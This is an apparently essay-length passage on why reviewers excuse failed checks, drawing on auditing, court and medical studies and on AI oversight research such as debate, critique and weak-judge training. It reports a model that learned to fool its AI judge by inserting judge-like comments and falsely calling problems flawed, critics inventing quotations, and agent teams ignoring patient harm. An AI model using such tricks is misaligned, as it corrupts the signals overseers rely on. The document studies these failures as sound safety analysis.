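When the measures had fallen by 41%, 16 of the 38 auditors still accepted the sales figure as reasonable. Most had evidently noticed the conflict, since the two groups rated its size at 7.9 and 7.2 out of 10 on average. This is unusually direct evidence that people notice a problem and accept the work anyway, but it is incomplete. Some auditors may have noticed nothing despite the high averages, and the researchers do not report what innocent explanations the auditors had in mind.

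Auditors who had received the high rating became no more likely to act as the warning signs grew worse, although the researchers had thought that praise might encourage further doubts. They were also less likely to plan to tell their manager about the most severe sign (53%, against 79% of the others). The researchers suggest that these auditors saw the rating as luck and did not want to risk it by raising another doubt. The auditors did expect the manager's next rating to be lower than they deserved. The drop from 70% to 44% is uncertain because the two most severe conditions had only 18 and 20 people, but Shipman (2021) reports that the published version of the research found across three experiments that such rewards can backfire.

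Consistent rewards seem to work better. Auditors whose own managers tended to reward justified but fruitless doubts were more likely to ask for more work, whichever rating they had received in the experiment. That could partly reflect which auditors end up with such managers. In a separate survey of 127 auditors, most of whom had evaluated subordinates, those who expected their own partner to approve gave a doubting staff member higher ratings. A supervisor may therefore penalise fruitless doubts for the same reason a junior avoids raising them. A 2024 paper by the same three researchers describes the junior's position as an ethical conflict between self-interest and protecting the public, according to a summary by NC State, Brazel's university.

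### Harder questions for unwelcome results

A reviewer who dreads the consequences of a failed check also has a motive to examine that check more closely than one that passed. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, gave auditors a deliberately crude test of a hypothetical bank's interest income. The auditors used loan balances at the start and end of the year to estimate the income, then compared their estimate with the bank's figure. A gap of $525,000 or more counted as material. The researchers arranged the data so that some auditors found a gap of $146,200 and others $792,300.

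The test was equally crude in both cases, but auditors who got the small gap rated the strength of its evidence at 3.9 out of 7, and those who got the large gap rated it at 2.9. Everyone then ran a better test with quarterly data for each type of loan, which pointed to a material misstatement. When the two groups rated the crude test again, they gave it 2.7 and 2.8. The auditors who got the unwelcome large gap had recognised the test's weakness from the start, while the others recognised it only after seeing better data.

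A difference in the ratings can be rational, because the same test can be stronger evidence when it passes than when it fails, or the reverse, depending on how often it misses errors and how often it raises false alarms. But that can't explain why auditors with a clean result lowered their rating of that same result. Hindsight might explain it, since the better test had contradicted the crude one. To rule this out, Glover and colleagues added a group in which both tests came out clean, and the rating still fell, from 3.7 to 3.1.

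The auditors had a practical reason to prefer a clean result. Of the 68 the researchers asked, 56 said an auditor would rather find no significant difference, mainly because it means less work. The auditors also knew enough to judge the test properly, but they did not apply that knowledge without a reminder. In a second experiment with 84 auditors, those who had to list the test's weaknesses before calculating anything rated a clean result at 3.3, compared with 4.1 for those who did not.

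In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez found a similar pattern outside auditing. People who received an unwelcome medical test result were more likely to repeat the test than people who received a welcome one, and they found more reasons to doubt the result.

Repeating a check after a failure is sensible, and in the earlier example a second check was the best response, but repeating it until it passes leads reviewers to accept wrong outputs. The check in that example passes 10% of wrong outputs. If a reviewer reruns it up to five times on each of the 45 wrong outputs that failed, and accepts an output as soon as it passes, the reviewer will accept about 18 of the 45, even if every rerun is independent.

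### Four minutes per case

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the plaintiff by default. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studied these rulings in debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases. The plaintiffs were companies that had bought the debts from the original lenders. If the court wrongly refuses a request, the company will notice and can press its case, but if the court wrongly grants one, the person with a reason to object is usually absent and may lose part of their wages to pay the debt.

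Court staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. They spend about four minutes on each and have to check more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds a page. The law students who later audited a sample of files for the researchers took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, court staff would need about 5,000 extra hours a year to review 30,000 requests.

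The audit covered 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. Four percent had major defects that should have barred judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal deadline. Ten percent contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct first. One part of the sample was drawn from all requests for judgment. Six of the 92 requests in that part had major defects, but the court rejected none of the 92 on the requirements that the researchers examined.

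These figures do not show whether court staff noticed the defects. With four minutes for 55 pages, an attorney could easily have missed the relevant page. Another might have seen two dates that did not match, assumed one was a typing error, and had no time to look further. The court's decision would be the same in both cases. A heavy workload makes both more likely because it leaves less time to check the pages and to test an innocent explanation.

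Auditors say that workload affects their judgement too. In a survey that Schaefer and Brazel summarise, auditors reported that they often worked past the point where quality starts to suffer, and 40% said their judgement, including their scepticism, begins to deteriorate. Another survey found that tight time budgets make auditors less sceptical, while inspections and reviews of their working papers make them more sceptical. This fits the threshold calculation, because an inspection raises the chance that someone will discover a wrong acceptance.

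### When reviewers reject too much

People made the opposite mistake in an experiment Worledge and colleagues ran to test an AI assistant. The researchers trained 66 law students to review the same kind of court files, giving them up to ten minutes per case. Some students worked alone, while others saw the assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the file.

The students working alone rejected 8 of the 11 cases with major defects, but also rejected 18% of the cases without any. The paper's accuracy figures for each requirement imply the following totals.

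| | Students alone | Students with the AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements marked as not satisfied | about 210 | about 150 |
| Share of those decisions that were wrong | about two-thirds | about half |
| Real defects caught, out of 89 | about 67 | about 75 |

Most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. Students generally followed the assistant's correct recommendations and caught most of its mistakes, but the paper does not report how often they dismissed a correct warning. With the assistant's help, they still missed about 7 of 19 defects involving the debtor's address, though it may not have flagged the ones they missed.

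The students differed from court staff in several ways that could explain why they rejected so much. They were new to the task, worked from an explicit checklist and had more time. They also had nothing to lose by rejecting a case, because no company would complain to them and no backlog would grow. In the second experiment by Glover and colleagues, auditing students were also more negative than practising auditors, rating the crude test's clean result at 2.9 compared with the auditors' 4.1. The researchers suggest this is because college courses concentrate on audit failures.

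Distrust of AI can also make people accept too much. In a 2022 experiment by Benjamin Commerford and colleagues, auditors received evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. They proposed smaller corrections, and so accepted more of the client's figure, when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. A reviewer who distrusts AI will reject too much of the work it does, but will also have a reason to explain away a failed check that an AI ran.

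People also seem more willing to dismiss warnings from a tool that someone else built, whether or not it uses AI. In a study that NC State (2025) describes, auditors saw a possible sign of fraud in the output of a data-analysis tool. Of those who had developed the tool, 54% said more work was needed and went to their boss or the client's management. Of those who had inherited it, only 26% thought more work was needed, or 34% if the tool came with memos on how it was developed. An auditor who inherits a tool can easily assume it is faulty, and may find it harder to defend its warning to an annoyed client. Most people who use AI to check work will rely on a tool they did not build.

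Reviewers are most likely to accept too much when a rejection makes work for them and a missed error surfaces late or hurts someone else, and to reject too much when the reverse is true. Suppose a reviewer takes the full blame for accepting bad work but bears only a tenth of the loss from rejecting good work. The reviewer's personal threshold for rejecting falls to a 0.1/(0.1 + 10), or about 1%, chance of error. An unchecked output in the earlier example had a 5% chance of being wrong, so this reviewer would reject everything that a check had not cleared.

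Too much trust can waste more time than too much suspicion. This happens in the model from *Counting the Bandages* when a missed error wastes the full 600 minutes and more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong. Under those conditions, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are wastes 33.5 minutes per draft, including the time someone spends dealing with missed errors. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only 7. But if only the reviewer's own time is counted, the trusting reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft and the suspicious one appears to lose about 12. A manager who judged reviewers by speed would therefore favour the trusting reviewer, whose mistake wastes nearly five times as much time overall.

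## What AI oversight methods assume about the judge

When developers train an AI system on a reviewer's verdicts, excusing a failure makes the system more likely to fail in the same way again, whereas a court official who excuses two mismatched dates affects one case. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements enter at every stage of current training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. Scalable oversight methods work largely by bringing problems to the judge's attention, so they depend on how the judge responds to those problems.

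### How a problem reaches the judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018, based on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In a debate, each of two AI systems has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge can hear about a failed check without running it. In consultancy, where a single AI system argues for one answer, the judge has to find any such failure alone.

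A debater rewarded for winning will object to right answers as well as wrong ones, so an objection is little evidence until the judge examines it. Even a confirmed lie may not settle which answer is right, because a debater can defend a true answer with an invented source, just as some of the false citations in *Lacey* stated the law correctly. A judge who sides with that debater because of other evidence has not explained the lie away.

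In a simpler method, one AI system answers and another writes a critique for the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also invented problems, so a judge who acted on every critique would reject sound work. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

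A third approach breaks a task into parts that are easier to check. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, discusses recursive debates, in which the debaters split up the task. Suppose an argument has 20 steps that must all be right, and a judge has a 5% chance of misjudging any one of them. A judge who ruled on every step would have a 64% chance of misjudging at least one. If an opponent picks out the step it considers wrong, the judge rules only on that step, with a 5% chance of error. This saves a lot of work, but the outcome now depends on one ruling, so the whole argument stands if the judge excuses a failure at that step.

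Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that current oversight methods that split a task into parts assume a single person can judge each part clearly and correctly. They expect some parts to remain so hard to judge that experts disagree about them. Splitting the task would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of research.

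### A judge who is wrong on a small share of questions

In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a way to run debates when no one knows which questions the human judge will get wrong. Their model treats the human as an oracle, which takes a question and returns an answer, and assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. The procedure can average out random errors by asking again. Systematic errors recur when a question is repeated, so the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

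The proposal builds this assumption into the rules of the debate. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may mark a set of questions making up at most ε of μ as unreliable. When the human answers one of these questions, Bob can replace the answer with one of his choice. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives errors on an ε fraction of questions.

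If people are bad at judging whether a missing source matters, and such questions make up less than ε of the total, Bob can mark them all and reverse every ruling that a missing source is harmless. Alice then can't win by persuading the judge that a case like *Varghese* is merely unpublished, and needs an argument that doesn't depend on that ruling.

Bob's set of questions is far too long to write out, so a saved copy of him, called Cliff, is asked about each question as it comes up. Cliff is reset every time to keep his answers consistent, and he is tested on a sample from μ to make sure he does not mark too many questions. The researchers acknowledge that Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

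A larger difficulty is the choice of μ. People might be wrong on only 0.1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters may learn to steer towards those questions. If half the questions in a debate come from that 0.1%, the judge is wrong about half the time, even though the 0.1% estimate was correct. Researchers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

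It is also unclear how to choose ε when nobody has an answer key. One suggestion is to give a sample of the questions to teams with more time and expertise. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, which bases ε on usefulness rather than safety. The rule may also be too strict, because the rulings that bear on any one claim may be such a tiny fraction of all possible questions that Bob could overwrite them all and defeat a true claim.

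### How excused failures affect training

A made-up example shows how excuses could affect training. Suppose, as before, that wrong answers fail a check 90% of the time and right answers fail it 10% of the time. The judge accepts every answer that passes and excuses a fraction e of the failures. The judge therefore accepts 0.9 + 0.1e of the right answers and 0.1 + 0.9e of the wrong ones, a gap of

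0.8 × (1 − e)

| Failures excused (e) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 40 points |
| 90% | 99% | 91% | 8 points |

A smaller gap weakens the training signal. When the judge excuses 90% of failures, it takes about 50 times as many verdicts to tell right answers from wrong ones as when the judge excuses none. But right answers still do better than wrong ones, so training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

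Excusing some kinds of failure more often than others can make a judge more likely to accept certain wrong answers. Suppose the judge excuses 90% of one kind of failure, such as a source that nobody can find, and 40% of all others. If right answers fail only in the other ways, the judge accepts 94% of them. The judge accepts 46% of ordinary wrong answers, but 91% of wrong answers whose only visible fault is a source that nobody can find.

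If an AI system gets 60% of questions right when it tries its best, the judge accepts about 75% of its answers. If the system instead always gave a wrong answer with an untraceable source, the judge would accept 91%. Honest attempts would have to be right about 94% of the time to be accepted as often. If the judge excused wrong answers equally often in both cases, it would accept honest attempts more often as long as some of them were right, however lenient it was.

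The example assumes that the system can produce the excusable kind of error at will, that training leads it to try, and that the judge never learns. None of these has to be true, but the example still shows that a judge's average leniency is not enough to predict the effect on training.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose assessing a debate design by whether its most persuasive answer is accurate. The judge in the example would pass this test because right answers have the highest acceptance rate. The problem is that right answers are hard to find. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) measures how far a method favours truth-telling over deception, which is closer to the gap in the table. Its result would depend on whether the benchmark included the deceptions that the judge excuses.

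### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. They kept the correct answers out of the training so they could measure when the model was fooling the judge.

When the judge saw only the model's solution, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. It also learned to declare that a problem was flawed, which gives the judge an innocent explanation for an answer that doesn't work out. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

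In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model kept most of its gains. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode them, and late in training it rarely did so. In early trials without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Believing every objection therefore leaves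 a judge as open to exploitation as excusing every failure does. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

Another experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, is closer to the problem of excuses. They trained one critic to say whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do this accurately. A second critic, trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. If it was stubborn, it was disregarding valid objections, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right. The judge could also work through these problems itself, which will be harder in fields where no calculation settles the answer.

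### How people respond to an opponent's objection

In early tests of debate in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Results improved when the debaters could see a passage that the judge could not, and in 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy under that condition. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used a similar set-up with AI debaters, and human judges did better than AI judges throughout.

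Some of these experiments let debaters cite verified quotations from the passage, so the judge knew the quotations were real. The benefit of debate mostly disappeared when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate, consultancy and direct answering with weak AI judges. In tasks without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

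In the most relevant recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected judgments from 507 people in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. In one experiment, 92 people read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In another, 80 people questioned a single copy that argued for one statement.

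| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 to 68 | 57 to 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. The counts of people who changed their minds, calculated from the study's percentages, suggest that it came from debate misleading far fewer of the initially correct judges than consultancy did. Debate did not correct a larger share of the initially wrong judges. A consultant arguing for a false statement faces no reply, so the opponent in a debate may have helped mainly by stopping false arguments from succeeding.

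The comparison between the two methods is less certain than the improvement within the debate group. The debate group happened to start below chance, which left it more room to improve. With groups this small, a difference in final accuracy as large as 57.6% versus 48.8% would arise by chance about one time in four. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time would also still reward the false side in 42% of debates.

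The experiment did not test whether judges act on a failed check. Judges were not allowed to look anything up, so when the debaters disagreed about a fact, a judge could find one claim more plausible but could not confirm either. In a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners, for example, one side said that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, while the other said that no working aircraft existed to ban. Judges also had to choose a side and could not wait for more evidence.

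The researchers did not record whether participants who chose the false statement had overlooked an objection, disbelieved it or excused it. The participants also had no means to check what the debaters said, unlike a judge who looks up a source, fails to find it and then hears an excuse. Carro and colleagues' debaters were not trained to win, so they had no chance to learn which faults people excuse. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people could search the web but had no opponent to point out errors, and they were no more accurate than GPT-4 after doing their research.

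Combining several judges helped when they voted separately. When the researchers formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. In another experiment, judges discussed the debate with each other after reading it. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

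### AI models as judges

AI judges lack some of a human reviewer's reasons to make excuses, such as a client they might annoy or a backlog, but they vary widely in how they respond to an objection. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. The larger models already knew many of the facts, so these results provide little evidence about how models judge work beyond their knowledge.

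Elasky and colleagues studied how AI judges respond to objections, using five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged them. The critic was free to agree, so its disagreement was more informative than that of a debater who must always object. The judge's score weighed right and wrong answers equally. Adding the critic raised that score by between 7 and 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

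The successful judges usually worked through the problem themselves, whether or not a critic was present. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge ran its own check in 67–82% of the correct verdicts sampled without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those sampled with one. It summarised the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. The critics in the unsuccessful pairs were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. Five pairs are too few to show which of these two weaknesses mattered more. When the judge skipped its own check, it was not explaining away a failure, because it never found out whether the critic's objection was valid.

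Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The benefit was mostly that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more important improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

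AI judges can also reject too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the judge always had the review that showed the violation. The researchers varied the account of how the recommendation had been produced, from no account to a detailed list of steps. The most elaborate version included a claim that the requirement the wrong recommendation broke had been double-checked.

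The judges caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, despite the false claims. But the longer accounts made some judges reject more correct recommendations. The share wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96% for one open model, and from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude models. About 60% of the wrong rejections included the complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint and many of the rejections. Even with labels, three of the five models rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew longer, often because the reviews did not confirm one of the requirements.

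These judges treated an inconclusive check as a failure. The people in Recchia and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake, becoming more confident when they found no contradiction, and either mistake weakens training. Without labels, the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations across the five models narrowed from about 60 percentage points with no account to 40 with a detailed one. The models were tested on only 19 recommendation tasks with visible errors, so the results do not show what AI judges do when an error is hidden or when someone offers an excuse for it.

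Using several AI judges may not help much. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the best judges made most of the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues also found that when three copies of one model discussed a debate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 26% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the right answer 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, though for panels of three the reversal could be due to chance.

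A model may also judge its own work during training, with no separate model as judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, finds that training a model on its own verdicts without reference answers fails because the verdicts do not reliably track correctness once the model has seen an answer.

### AI agents that notice a problem and leave it

AI systems can also notice a problem and proceed anyway. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because treating enough patients to catch 95% of cases would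 cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

The teams' programs generally missed more cases than the single agents' programs. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams, while for two other models the difference was 5 points or less. Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, justify it or leave it to another agent.

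Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. In the statistical analysis, this difference fell to 17 points after accounting for whether anyone had tested the program and noticed harm, and to 4 points after accounting for whether anyone had then tried to fix it. So more of the gap came from what agents did about a known problem than from failing to find it.

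The analysis is correlational, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each program's results. In a second task, building a news recommender, these behaviours explained the gap less well. An agent that left a problem alone may also have been following its instructions to stay within its own part of the work, or may have prioritised the cost limit. An agent that justifies harm as necessary to meet a budget is making a trade-off, not explaining the problem away.

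Review by other agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models might behave differently.

### Reviewing automated alignment research

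Some researchers hope to use AI agents to work out how to align more powerful AI systems, with people reviewing the results. Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer have each published a version of this plan. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

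Bowkis and colleagues begin with the difficulty of finding out whether a powerful AI system is dangerous. Researchers can't safely test this by deploying the system, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much they can infer from that evidence about the real system. Experts disagree about such judgements, and Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic errors in them.

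Training on human approval would then leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument also applies to errors that reviewers notice but excuse, because those win approval too. Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect errors to be hard to find. AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, may produce arguments that people can't follow, and can write papers faster than anyone can carefully review them.

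A second problem arises even if every paper is sound. Suppose ten papers each have a 5% chance of being misleading about whether a new system is safe. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten trillion if their faults are independent, but 5% if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false. Papers written by copies of one model may share assumptions that no reviewer has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, cannot satisfactorily combine evidence of this kind.

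One reply is that human research also contains errors, and science makes progress anyway. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for fields where later work exposes earlier mistakes. They think it fails for the most dangerous systems, because developers might discover an error in a safety assessment only after deploying the system. Their answer is strong where a single failure would be catastrophic, but weaker for early stages of the plan, when developers can still study and correct the mistakes of less capable systems.

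Another reply is that models trained on enough tasks with checkable answers will learn to do well on tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues answer that the apparent examples, such as good writing, are tasks people can already judge well, so training on human feedback could explain the improvement. They still regard learning from easier tasks as one of the two leading approaches, alongside better oversight, although nobody can confirm that it has worked on a task people can't judge.

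The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues partly supports both sides. The model learned to produce errors that its judge accepted, as Bowkis and colleagues would predict, but adding a critic greatly slowed this learning. The researchers could see both effects only because they had the correct answers. To study the problem in research, Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another look for them with AI help. They also suggest using completed research projects that the agents have not seen, so that the right conclusions are already known.

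## Rules that make a failed check count

Debate and similar methods can alert a judge to a failed check, but the judge can still excuse it. Regulators, hospitals and publishers have written rules that limit this freedom, and researchers have tested some of the medical rules in randomised trials.

### Corroborating the explanation

The most direct rule forbids relying on an innocent explanation until someone has tested it. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies. Its *Auditing Standard 13* includes an example of proper scepticism where there is a risk of fraud, which is to corroborate management's explanations of important matters. The corroboration can come from a third party, a specialist or documents from an independent source.

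Corroboration can change the odds far more than an explanation alone. In the earlier example, an output that had failed one check had a 32% chance of being wrong, and a plausible excuse from the AI lowered that only to 31%. Suppose an independent source would confirm the excuse for 80% of sound outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If the source confirms it, the chance of error falls to about 3%, well below the 9% threshold for rejection.

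An auditor trying to corroborate an explanation may look only for support. If a hotel's managers attribute extra revenue to higher prices, a price list can confirm that prices rose, but only the booking records could show that the rooms stood empty. The revised fraud standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use, requires auditors to design procedures that are not biased towards evidence that either corroborates or contradicts management's assertions (*ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025).

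Both boards have also proposed changes to their rules on analytical procedures such as the hotel revenue estimate. The PCAOB proposed a new standard in June 2024 (PCAOB, *Substantive Analytical Procedures*). In August 2026, the IAASB proposed revising its standard on these procedures, along with its standards on audit evidence and responses to risk (IAASB, 2026). It is taking comments until December 15, 2026.

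The Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry group, objected to parts of the US proposal in its comment letter, *PCAOB Substantive Analytical Procedures Proposal* (2024). It supported modernising the standard but wanted to remove an upper limit on the threshold for evaluating differences. It also opposed a requirement to examine outside information in some cases. The limit matters because a high threshold can prevent a check from failing. If the hotel's auditor investigates only gaps above $1.5 million, the $1.3 million gap needs no explanation.

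Requiring corroboration does not ensure that people act on it, and many of the 67 auditors in the planning experiment left their plans unchanged despite such a requirement. A source can also look independent when it isn't, as in the Wirecard case. Corroboration takes time, so it makes sense to reserve it for important matters. It should usually be quicker for a reviewer of AI work, who can often open the cited source directly.

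### Blocking a drug order

A rule can also change what happens if the reviewer does nothing further. Most drug alerts let the doctor carry on after a click or two. In August 2006 two Philadelphia hospitals began testing a stronger alert for orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. The alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

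The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. The ten-minute limit may have made the usual arrangement look worse than it was, because a pharmacist who persuaded a doctor after half an hour would not have raised its percentage.

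The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the block had to wait for a drug they needed, the antibiotic for two of them and warfarin for the other two. Penn Medicine reports that none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that using the pharmacists as a comparison would be unethical.

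If the clinicians with the block had responded like those without it, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The block therefore changed about 85 orders and caused four known delays, or one delay for every 21 changed orders. If a delay were as harmful as a bleed, the block would have been worthwhile only if more than one in 21 of those orders would have caused a bleed. We can't tell whether that was so, because the published results cover orders and not bleeds. Combining the drugs was also sometimes correct, as with some HIV patients, and about 300 patients a year at the hospitals still received both.

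Delay was dangerous here because some patients needed a drug immediately. Most written reports can wait a day, so automatically holding a report after a failed check should do less harm than blocking a prescription. Such a rule still needs a quick way to release urgent reports.

### Requiring a reason

Hospitals' lists of override reasons vary, so the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality paid for a proposed standard. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, gathered reasons from 30 articles and six organisations and sorted them into six groups:

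- the advice does not apply to the patient
- the advice comes at a bad time or in the wrong setting
- the recipient doubts the evidence behind it
- the recipient worries about the effect on the patient's health
- the patient does not want what it recommends
- following it is inconvenient or not feasible

The list, which does not represent the agency's official position, is mainly meant to help developers improve alerts. If doctors at many hospitals reject the same alert because it does not apply to their patients, its developers can look for the fault. That could lead to more repairs, but it would not by itself make anyone reconsider an override.

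*Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025) suggests shorter wording for all 28 subcategories because the categories were too broad to show to doctors. Some entries have a blank for details such as the drug, procedure or allergy that makes the advice unsuitable. A colleague can check a named allergy against the patient's chart but has little to look up if the reason given is "not clinically significant". The report recommends pilot tests at several health systems.

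Trials disagree about whether asking for a reason changes decisions. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested an alert about taking warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Prescribers had to pause and enter a "reason for override", according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of these alerts, compared with 28% of ordinary ones that required no response. The trial had 1,963 clinicians, but its result is imprecise. With the new alert, the odds of an inappropriate order could have been anywhere from 31% lower to about twice as high.

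Asking clinicians for a written justification reduced antibiotic prescribing for colds and similar infections that antibiotics do not help. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, which reports a pilot trial, describes a prompt that summarised the guideline and asked the clinician to type a justification, which other clinicians could read in the patient's record. If the clinician left it blank, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the prescription, no justification was needed and the statement was not added.

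The main trial included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices with the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices with no such intervention. The smaller pilot had found no significant effect, according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*.

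| What the clinician had to do | Outcome | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify by an inconvenient method that the patient needs both drugs | Dropped the order | 57% | 14% |
| Enter a reason for the override | Dropped the order | 25% | 28% |
| Write a justification that colleagues can read | Prescribed inappropriately | 5% | 13% |

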